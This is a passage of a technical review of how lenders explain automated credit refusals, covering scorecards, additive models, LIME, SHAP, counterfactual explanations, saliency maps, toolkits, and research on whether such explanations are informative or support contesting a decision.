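To build a scorecard, a developer divides each feature's values into categories, such as bands of credit use. For each category, the developer divides the share of past defaulters who fall into it by the share of other past borrowers who do. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the category's weight of evidence. If 30 percent of defaulters but only 10 percent of other borrowers used more than 80 percent of their credit, the ratio is 3 and the weight of evidence is about 1.1.

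Features overlap, since people who are short of money tend to have both high balances and late payments. The developer therefore fits a logistic regression, which gives each feature a coefficient that accounts for the others. A category's contribution to the score is its weight of evidence multiplied by the feature's coefficient, and the lender usually rescales this contribution into whole points.

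The bank can then explain a refusal using only subtraction, as in both of Regulation B's example methods. But a card with one line per feature cannot represent the bank's rule about short histories and high credit use, because the combination would need its own line.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), all from Wells Fargo, object to sorting continuous features into bands. Two applicants with almost identical credit use can fall on either side of a boundary and get different scores. Nair and colleagues think no lender could justify that difference to the applicant it refused. This objection seems too strict, because any cut-off separates some nearly identical applicants, and people can at least see where the bands in a published table begin and end.

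### Additive models

An additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each feature. The score is the sum of the curves' values:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ might be credit use and g₁ the curve that turns it into a contribution. The curve can have almost any shape, so risk could stay flat up to 30 percent use and then climb steeply. An applicant's explanation gives, for each feature, the height of the curve at the applicant's value minus its height at the comparison profile's value.

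Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a popular version. *Analyzing Country-Level Vaccination Rates and Determinants of Practical Capacity* (2025), which used an EBM, describes how the model is trained. The program fits a small decision tree to one feature, fits the next feature's tree to the errors that remain, and cycles through the features many times. Each step is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Finally, the program combines each feature's trees into that feature's curve. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) report in *InterpretML* that an EBM can be as accurate as many models that people cannot interpret.

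Additive models can also include terms for pairs of features. If the bank's model had a term for credit history and credit use together, the applicant's breakdown could be 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries and 4 for the pair. The pair would be the main reason for the refusal. If the bank wanted one feature per reason and split the 4 equally, as Nair and colleagues would, credit history and credit use would get 2 each and come last.

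### LIME

LIME builds a small readable model that imitates the complex one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any kind of classifier, including those that work on text and images. To explain a refusal, the software would create thousands of variations on the applicant's file and run each of them through the bank's model. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the variations that most resemble the real file. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

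Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the bank's model, z is a variation and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the applicant. A limit on the number of features keeps the result short. The weights in g are the explanation.

For text, the variations leave out some of the words. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right 94 percent of the time on posts outside its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted the classifier.

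Someone has to choose how quickly π falls with distance, and that choice can change the explanation. Suppose each variation either keeps or corrects each of the applicant's four problems, which makes sixteen possible files. If all sixteen count equally, the weights are 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries, and 2 each for the short history and the credit use. If only the applicant's own file and the four files with a single correction count, the weights for the short history and the credit use rise to 4 each, because correcting either problem removes their whole joint effect. A bank that sent two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries in the first case, and the short history and the credit use in the second.

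Nair and colleagues decided against using LIME in refusal letters for a related reason. The letter has to explain the difference between the refused applicant and an approved profile that is far away, and a simple model that fits well around the applicant may be badly wrong about that profile.

### SHAP

SHAP uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its partners. A partner's contribution may depend on who has already joined, so the method averages what each partner adds over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee applied this to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treating features as the partners and the model's output as the gain.

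For a model with n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values, so the last bracket is what feature i adds to the score when it is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

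The applicant's four problems can enter in 24 orders. The delinquency adds 3 in all of them and the inquiries add 2.5. High credit use adds 4 in the 12 orders where it enters after the short history and nothing in the 12 where it enters before it, so its average contribution is 2. The short history gets 2 by the same calculation. The delinquency and the inquiries contribute the most, so a notice with two reasons would list them.

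These numbers add up to 9.5, the gap between the applicant and the approved profile. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one way of dividing the gap has this property and two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no share. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

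The proof takes v(S) as given, but a credit model cannot run with half its inputs missing, so the software must fill in values for the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways to do this and shows that they can lead to very different results. One takes the missing values from a single reference profile. Another repeats the calculation for many profiles and averages the results. A third averages the model's output over people who match the applicant on the features in S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, although in practice they often simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent.

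Filling the gaps with zeros is risky because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out. In a credit file, zero recent inquiries is the best possible value, whereas zero months since the last missed payment is the worst.

For a model that only adds up a separate contribution from each feature, SHAP gives the same answer as a scorecard. It assigns each feature its contribution for the applicant minus its average contribution across the reference group. This is the first example method in Regulation B if the reference group is applicants who barely passed. SHAP extends the comparison to models in which features interact.

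### Why the reference profile matters

Suppose the bank compared the applicant with a different approved profile, one with high credit use but a long history, no delinquency and no inquiries. High use alone adds nothing, so this profile also scores 0. Credit use now gets no share of the gap, because the applicant and the profile both have high use. The short history contributes the full 4, the delinquency 3 and the inquiries 2.5. The notice would name the short history and the delinquency, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

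Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit data to measure how often the leading reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them most like the refused applicant. Switching between these two groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants. Keeping the comparison group the same but replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7 percent. In this experiment, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason more than the model's errors did.

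One of the simulated applicants had a seriously overdue account and used 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The random group also used 53 percent on average, but only about half of them had ever been 30 days late. Against that group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, while credit use and the related balances and limits made a slightly negative contribution. (One contribution can exceed the gap when others are negative.) Everyone in the similar group had been late at some point, but they used only 27 percent of their credit. Against them, delinquency's contribution fell to 0.61 and credit use's rose to 1.14. This case was chosen because the change was unusually large.

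Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice of comparison group as a matter of policy, since the Shapley formula does not determine it. Comparing the applicant with a random sample of people who just qualified shows how the applicant differs from that group, while using only similar people who just qualified shows what separates the applicant from people with much the same record. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the bank should choose one before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick whichever group produces the more convenient reason.

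### From contributions to reasons: the Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues set out a full procedure for turning a model's output into reasons for a refusal. The lender groups related features and chooses an approved profile. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the gap between the profile and the applicant among the groups, ranks the results, and gives the top groups as the reasons in the notice. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

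The procedure uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, because credit models usually have a simpler form on that scale. It fills in absent features from a single profile, so it only has to run the model on mixtures of the applicant's file and that profile. With 20 groups, there are about a million mixtures, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable.

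A demonstration of the procedure used simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features and a neural network as the model. The approved profile had an estimated default risk of 1.6 percent, and the lender refused anyone above 25 percent. One refused applicant, with a risk of 29.4 percent, had a short credit history and several recent inquiries. The short history accounted for 59 percent of the gap between the applicant's risk and the approved profile's, and the inquiries accounted for 36 percent, so those would be the two reasons for the refusal.

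The second applicant, with a risk of 85.8 percent, shows why grouping matters. Three of the ten features measured late payment in slightly different ways. Without grouping, the largest contributions were the number of accounts 30 days past due (31 percent), the total amount past due (29 percent) and credit age (26 percent). A notice with two reasons would have mentioned late payment twice and left out credit age. After grouping, late payment contributed 76 percent, credit age 30 percent and balances a small negative amount, so the notice could name both late payment and credit age.

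Grouping features also avoids creating some impossible files. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so if the software replaces only one of these three, the model scores an applicant who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace all three together. They warn that adding up the SHAP values of a group's features does not generally give the right figure for the group. For the second applicant, the SHAP values of the two balance features add up to −0.17, but the correct figure for the group is −0.33.

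A group's name may also be too vague for a notice. If "revolving credit" ranks first, the lender still has to decide whether to write that the balance was too high, the limit too low or the use of credit too heavy.

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly build the approved profile from the best or nearly best value of every feature. They suggest that medians or other percentiles would be more reasonable, and use the 75th percentile in their example. They also discuss using the point on the approval line nearest to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to that line, because a refusal letter should show where the application fell short of the standard for approval.

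The first applicant's figures support them. On the log-odds scale, this person was 3.24 away from the approved profile but only 0.22 from the cut-off, so the procedure explains a gap about fifteen times as large as the one the applicant had to close. The age of their credit may well be the main difference from an ideal customer, but a much smaller improvement in something else might have been enough for approval.

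Nair and colleagues also want lenders to constrain their models so that risk never falls when, for example, the number of late payments rises. Otherwise a correct calculation could produce an absurd reason, such as too few late payments. The constraint did not reduce accuracy in their test. On customers held back for testing, the constrained network scored 0.797 and the unconstrained one 0.787 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks good and bad risks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

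### Counterfactual search

In an example of a counterfactual explanation from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. Their method starts from the applicant's file x and looks for a nearby file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output for the new file is close to the desired result y′. The second measures how far the new file is from the real one. The software increases λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y′.

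The measure of distance has a large effect, because a change of one year is hard to compare with a change of £1,000. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data and add up the results. Adding absolute changes rather than their squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues tested their counterfactual search on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With a crude distance measure, the search produced impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. With a better measure, it changed only the exam score, except for black students, whose race it also changed to white. This revealed that the model's prediction depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was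 irrelevant.

This search works best when the model's output changes smoothly, because the software can then follow the slope towards a file that gets a better result. A gradient-boosted model's output changes in steps and has no useful slope, so a lender needs another search method, such as trying combinations of changes to the file.

For the refused applicant, a short list is enough:

| Change to the file | Risk score | Decision |
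|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | Refused |
| Delinquency removed | 6.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries removed | 7 | Refused |
| Credit use lowered | 5.5 | Approved |
| Credit history lengthened | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency and inquiries both removed | 4 | Approved |

Either a longer credit history or lower credit use would be enough for approval, but the applicant cannot lengthen a credit history quickly. A search limited to one change that the applicant can make soon would therefore return credit use, which the two-reason notice leaves out. Fixing only one of the two problems in the notice would not be enough for approval.

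Both answers are correct. The notice lists the factors that counted most, so it is the better guide to which entries to check. The counterfactual is better advice for an applicant whose file is accurate and who wants the loan soon. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, draw a similar distinction between justifying a decision and guiding the person's next step.

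Advice about features can still be hard to act on. Barocas and colleagues describe a loan applicant who needs a higher income and finds a better-paid job. Changing jobs resets the applicant's length of employment, which the model also uses, so the applicant may be refused again. Waiting for a raise improves both features, and a smaller raise than the bank suggested might be enough.

Advice may also stop being valid by the time an applicant has followed it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant to increase an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving that much takes two years, and the bank has not said whether the advice will still hold when the applicant is two years older. The paper proposes adding a card that states the limits of the advice. For a model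 trained on German credit data, the card states that savings above 100 marks will be enough as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but that a change of job could alter the result.

Some tools offer several counterfactuals at once. DiCE, one of the methods Sovrano and colleagues assessed, searches for a varied set, so an applicant who cannot pay down a credit card might find another option.

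### Saliency maps for images

Unlike the features in a credit file, the pixels in an image have no names, so a list of the thousand most important ones would not be useful. Software therefore usually explains a result with a saliency map, a picture of the regions that mattered to it. For example, a radiologist might see a bright patch over the part of a scan that raised the model's estimate of disease.

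*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a way to make such a map from the model's gradient. For each pixel, the software calculates how much a tiny change in brightness would alter the score for the chosen class, such as "dog". Pixels with a large effect appear bright on the map. This takes very little computing, since neural networks calculate similar gradients during training.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes another approach, which covers part of the image and runs the model again. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when a patch hides the animal's face, the face was important. LIME is similar but divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out many different combinations of them and fits its simple model to the results.

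Gradients can mislead when the model is already certain, because a tiny change then has almost no effect on the score. Integrated gradients, a method related to the Shapley value, deals with this by starting from a reference image, often a black one, and gradually changing it into the real image. Each pixel's credit is its average gradient over these steps multiplied by its total change. As with SHAP, the result depends on the reference. With a black reference, black pixels get no credit, even if the model responded to them.

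These maps all show where the model was sensitive, but not which features it responded to there. A bright patch on a lung scan could mean that the model responded to the shape of a shadow, its density or a label the hospital added to the image.

### Toolkits and engineering constraints

Few companies need to program these methods themselves, because Lundberg and Lee released their code as the open-source SHAP library, which has separate versions for different kinds of model. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for models built from decision trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks. KernelSHAP works with any model but takes longer. It runs the model on a sample of feature combinations and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, much as LIME does, but it weights the combinations so that the fitted coefficients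 approximate the Shapley values.

Microsoft's InterpretML package provides readable models and post hoc methods through one interface, so a bank could train an EBM and compare it with a LIME explanation of an existing model. It also includes partial dependence plots, a global method that shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* introduced IBM's AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), which covers a wider range of questions. It includes models made of short rules and a method that finds similar past cases, which suits the loan officer. Its contrastive method looks for a minimal set of facts that is enough for the decision, and for things that must be absent for the decision to stand.

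The large cloud companies sell similar calculations as part of their machine learning services. As of 2025, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify used KernelSHAP. Google's Vertex AI offered a sampled version of the Shapley value for models such as decision trees and integrated gradients for neural networks. Microsoft's Azure combined InterpretML with counterfactuals from DiCE. If a customer did not supply a reference profile, Amazon's service calculated one by clustering the data. That may be good enough for debugging, but a typical record might not describe an applicant the lender would approve, so a lender writing refusal letters should supply its own profile.

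Computing time limits what a company can explain immediately. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for an image classifier. Hardware is much faster now, but computing time still depends largely on how many times the software has to run the model. With six groups of features and 50 comparison applicants, Sudjianto and Burakov's exact method needs 3,200 model runs for each refusal. That takes little time with a small credit model but a lot with a large neural network.

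Engineers also have to choose the scale of the output. Contributions in log-odds can be added together, but they do not translate into fixed changes in risk. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a default risk of 1.6 percent to about 4 percent, and a risk of 50 percent to about 73 percent. A loan officer who sees only "+1.0" next to a feature may badly misjudge how much it changes the risk.

LIME and KernelSHAP usually work from random samples, so two runs on the same applicant's file can give slightly different numbers. This matters only when two contributions are nearly equal, because a second run might then swap the reasons in a refusal notice. A bank that expects to defend its notices can use more samples and fix the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws. To reproduce an explanation years later, it must also keep the model version, the reference profile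 and the applicant's data from the day of the refusal.

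## What proofs and conceptual arguments show about these methods

A bank can calculate an explanation correctly without showing the applicant how its model would treat any other application. An applicant told that paying down a card would have led to approval wants to know whether doing so will get next year's application approved. Recent mathematical and philosophical work examines when an explanation supports that conclusion, and when it gives grounds for reversing a refusal.

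### When an explanation is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the decision alone does. Faithfulness does not guarantee this, since an explanation that only repeats the model's score is perfectly faithful but adds no information.

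The formal definition starts with F, the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. Once the recipient knows the applicant's score, they can discard every model that would have given a different one. The models that remain form the set F_predict. The explanation lets them discard further models, those that do not fit it, which leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other files and compare the predictions that each set allows on them. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that

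F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S

which means that the explanation has ruled out at least one pattern of predictions on the sample.

How much a gradient reveals about a model depends on what the recipient already knows. If they know that the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient at an applicant's file gives them every weight, and the gradient and score together determine the whole model. But if the model might also contain fluctuations too small to matter to anyone's score, the gradient at a single point could be almost anything, so it is uninformative.

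Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. To explain an applicant's score, SHAP mixes the applicant's values with other people's, so the SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its output for files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. If features vary continuously, randomly chosen files almost never share a value with the applicant's, so a deep enough tree can assign them any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The proof also covers additive models built from deep trees and any finite number of explanations, so even SHAP values for thousands of customers are uninformative.

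This proof does not directly apply to every credit file. Many entries are counts or categories, such as the number of recent inquiries, and applicants often have the same values. SHAP is informative for models whose output is constant within each cell of a fixed grid, provided that real cases occur throughout the grid. If two features always move together, SHAP can become uninformative again, because it also uses combinations of feature values that no applicant has.

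SHAP is also informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, but this result may have little practical value. A model that adds up 100 trees, each three questions deep, could be 300 questions deep when written as a single tree. SHAP would count as informative for this model, but the proof for a tree of depth K relies on a sample of about 2^K cases, and 2^300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as a minimum requirement. They define it as a yes-or-no property and leave the question of how much people learn to later work.

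### Why a counterfactual can mislead

A counterfactual identifies one application that the model would approve, but people naturally infer more from it. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues write that an applicant who is told to save more is likely to assume that saving more than the stated amount would also work, that small changes in other features would not matter, and that people in a similar position would get similar advice.

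These assumptions are reasonable if approvals and refusals occupy large, regular regions, but they can all fail if the boundary is jagged and the approved file lies in a small region surrounded by refusals. Günther and colleagues found both patterns in models trained on the same American income data. A single decision tree had a simple boundary around their example, while the boundary of a random forest, which combines many trees, was so irregular that working more hours than in the counterfactual made the prediction unfavourable again.

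The theory distinguishes strong and weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual is the file closest to the applicant's that gets a different decision, so every closer file gets the same decision as the applicant. It therefore shows the model's decision across a whole region, which is informative even for very complex models. A weak counterfactual is a nearby file that gets a different decision. If the model could be very complex, this reveals nothing about the decision on any other file. Practical software usually finds weak counterfactuals because its search cannot guarantee that no closer file exists.

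Even a strong counterfactual is less helpful to an applicant than it sounds, because it guarantees that smaller changes will fail but not that slightly larger ones will succeed.

### What a SHAP value says about changing a feature

When a model is additive, SHAP values show the effect of changing a feature, because each value then depends only on its own feature. For example, the difference between the SHAP values for 80 percent and 30 percent credit use is exactly how much the score would change if credit use moved from one to the other.

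When features interact, a feature's SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing that feature. In the running example, SHAP assigns 2 points to high credit use, but lowering credit use would cut the applicant's risk score by 4 points, or not at all if the credit history had already lengthened.

Plotting many people's SHAP values for a feature does not necessarily show how changing that feature would affect a prediction. Günther and colleagues trained a model to predict heart disease and looked at one patient alongside the 50 most similar ones. Within this group, the SHAP values for age rose with age, which suggests that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. This can happen because other features' SHAP values can also change with age, and a plot for age leaves them out.

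In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that for moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the refused applicant, this could mean scoring the file again with lower credit use.

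### Explanation Cards

An Explanation Card adds the results of such checks to the explanation. For a counterfactual, the bank looks for a range of values for each feature within which the model still approves the applicant. If x_C is the recommended file, f the model's score and t the score needed for approval, the counterfactual is stable when there are limits l and u such that

f(x) ≥ t for all l < x < u, where l < x_C < u

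A counterfactual is stable around the input if the model also refuses every applicant whose file is within some range of the original applicant's, and the same change would get all of them approved. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either guarantee is informative, even if the model could be any continuous function, and that one with neither is not. A guarantee that even higher savings would also lead to approval is not enough by itself, because it covers only files that are identical in every other respect.

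The sample loan card also lists housing and other loans as irrelevant. According to the card, a change in the number of dependants could alter the decision, and similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

A second card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week instead of 25. The favourable prediction is guaranteed only if the person does not go on to a higher degree, a condition that is hard to guess from the counterfactual alone.

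For SHAP, the card covers a group of similar cases. The values are locally stable if each one stays within a stated tolerance throughout the group:

|Φⱼ(x) − Φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ

Here Φⱼ(x₀) is the SHAP value of feature j for the person, and εⱼ is the tolerance. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the model's average, so the prediction cannot vary by more than the sum of the tolerances. If a patient's score is 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.2, every similar patient must score between 0.5 and 0.9. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with a sufficiently tight guarantee of this kind are informative. The card also plots upper and lower limits on how the prediction would move if a feature changed, to show whether the SHAP values reflect that effect.

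A card cannot improve a bad explanation. If the range around a counterfactual is tiny, the applicant learns only that the advice is fragile. If the limits on a SHAP plot are far apart, the doctor learns to disregard it. The sample loan card was also an easy case, because the branches of a single decision tree give the range directly. A card describes the current model, so its guarantees may lapse if the bank retrains the model before the applicant returns. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings. Even a perfect card does not help an applicant who thinks the refusal itself was wrong.

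### Errors nearby and errors in the case

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence would oblige a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a loan refusal. They assume the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and has chosen how much risk to accept. They distinguish four claims an applicant might make, listed here from strongest to weakest.

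| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features justify approval at the bank's chosen level of risk | Wrong input values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
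| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misjudges the probability in some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

An Anchor is a rule that is almost always enough to produce the decision. In the running example, a delinquency, a short history and high credit use are together enough for a refusal, whatever the number of inquiries.

Explanations of these kinds reach only the two lower levels. In German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whose request for 1,344 marks was refused by their model. The counterfactual explanation was that the model would have approved a request for 1,382 marks. A LIME explanation also indicated that asking for more improved the applicant's chances. Two such similar requests presumably deserve the same answer, so one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

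The proof uses a model with a single feature, equal to the true probability of repayment. The bank should approve anyone above 0.5, but its model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone refused at 0.20 can point out that the model approves a similar person at 0.26, but that person should have been refused too. The intuition that similar people should be treated alike can also be mistaken, since a lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently.

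The argument is sound, but the German example is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and set no limit on the decision tree's depth. The tree was right in 68 percent of test cases. About 70 percent of the people in the data were good credit risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

### What would overturn a refusal

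Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Suppose the bank repeats the training process to get 100 models that perform equally well overall, but 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability that the process produces a wrong decision for this applicant is at least the smaller share, here estimated at 40 percent.

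This evidence concerns the applicant's own file, so it is more relevant than an error in a similar case. But it measures the reliability of the process and does not show that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the 40 models that approved the application are wrong. Predictive multiplicity is therefore a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest.

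Wrong input values give an applicant a stronger case against a refusal. If the applicant proves that an entry is false and the model approves the corrected file, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's output. To find such an error and check whether it changes the decision, the applicant needs to see the data and try other values in the model. Correcting an error may still not be enough. In the running example, removing the delinquency alone does not lead to approval.

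People affected by a decision may also have relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that a decision should take account of all available evidence. They prove that, on average, ideal predictions based on more features lead to at most as many wrong decisions as those based on fewer. This result doesn't determine the right decision in an individual case. The bank usually has no model of how a job contract affects the risk, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and the bank has to judge that argument.

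Giving people evidence to challenge automated decisions costs money, and letting them query a model may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a bank that cannot support such challenges perhaps should not automate its decisions. They also think the GDPR arguably already gives people access to this evidence.

### Letting applicants choose the questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that would overturn a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review. They adopt the lower standard, under which a decision is contestable if the person has enough information to demand a review.

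A counterfactual can meet that standard, and for some complaints it is the best evidence. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" shows that the decision itself was faulty, even if the model predicted the person's performance correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, which helps explain why they see less value in counterfactuals.

Other complaints need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would have helped Behm to know that a better result would have led to an interview. Behm would also have had to show that the disorder caused the poor result and had little bearing on the job.

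Counterfactuals that reveal discrimination can be hard to obtain. Software designed for recourse looks for changes people can make, but evidence of discrimination usually involves traits they can't change, such as race or age. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones. Checking them all is laborious because features must be tested in combination as well as individually. For example, changing only a black woman's race or only her sex might not reverse her rejection, even though changing both would. With ten such features, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

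Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own on the model. The number would have to be limited, since enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers with legal and technical knowledge would help people choose their questions. This would be expensive, and Huang and Grote acknowledge that better-off people might use what they learn to game the system. For simple data errors, they recommend the much easier step of showing people their records and asking whether they are correct.

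### Explanation or justification

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that people are owed a justification, and that technical explanations given to consumers create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company can formally comply with a transparency rule while giving the customer nothing useful. For example, a bank might report that an applicant's age contributed 40 percent towards a refusal without explaining why age should matter.

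The paper borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge does not have to describe which neurons fired during deliberation but must give reasons for the ruling, and a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert decided. The paper argues that a bank that relies on a credit score should also give reasons. Its refusal letter should set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. The paper cites in support the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic.

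Such a letter would let the applicant dispute a fact or object that an old debt should no longer count. But a judge is supposed to decide the case for the stated reasons, and a higher court can examine them. A bank could write a persuasive letter citing respectable reasons that its model never used, which neither EU nor US law allows. It therefore still needs a faithful technical explanation to base its justification on. The paper partly accepts this, since it calls for staff to turn technical results into something customers can act on.

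Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that when the parties' interests conflict, post hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the transparency the law is meant to secure, and that other mechanisms can often serve the law's objectives better. A justification written by the bank has the same weakness unless someone independent can check it against the model.

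### What explanations can still do

Many uses of explanations do not require proof that a decision was wrong. An applicant who learns that a delinquency lowered their score can check their own records to see whether the debt is theirs. For this, the explanation has to name the right entry, but the applicant does not need to know how the model treats anyone else.

Recourse is also possible without a general understanding of the model, because the applicant needs only one realistic set of changes that will lead to approval. Even if the model is irregular, a bank could make its advice reliable by promising to honour it for a year. Engineers can tolerate more uncertainty, since they can test a hint and discard it if it is misleading. Günther and colleagues themselves accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data.

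Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that, in general, no single attribution method can both always point people towards a better outcome and give similar people similar explanations. For example, the easiest way to get approved may differ between two almost identical applicants, so the advice has to change abruptly between them. One way around this is to offer several explanations at once.

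### How often the problem arises

Proofs can show that an explanation might mislead, but not how often banks use models irregular enough for this to happen. Günther and colleagues concede that a bank may be unlikely to use a model as odd as the one in their illustration, but they argue that the applicant cannot know this. That is a good argument for disclosure, but not evidence that most counterfactuals are unreliable.

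Some credit models avoid much of the problem. A points scorecard with one line per feature is additive, so its SHAP values show the effect of changing a feature. It also helps to require, as Nair and colleagues recommend, that improving a feature never raises the estimated risk. If this constraint covers every feature, an applicant who makes larger improvements than those in the counterfactual will still be approved, provided nothing else in the file gets worse.

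Ordinary models can mislead people too. The heart disease model that gave the wrong impression about age was a boosted model with 100 trees, each at most three questions deep, and many credit models are built in a similar way. To find out how common the problem is in lending, researchers would need access to banks' models and a sample of real refusals. They could then measure how far an applicant's other circumstances can change before the bank's advice stops working.

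## What tests on models and data show

Researchers who cannot examine a bank's own model can train similar models on real credit files and test explanations of those models. They first need a way to measure faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the way a model works, and the common measures can give conflicting results.

### Measuring faithfulness

Most measures change the input and record the effect on the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues compare three well-known ones. In the formulas below, s(x) is the score for the applicant's file x, and a higher score means stronger support for the refusal.

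Infidelity tests an explanation that gives each feature a number. The tester changes the file by some amount I, uses the explanation's numbers φ to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error:

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

E stands for the average over many such changes. A low result is good, because it means the numbers predicted the model's behaviour.

The other two measures test a list of named features, R:

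Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

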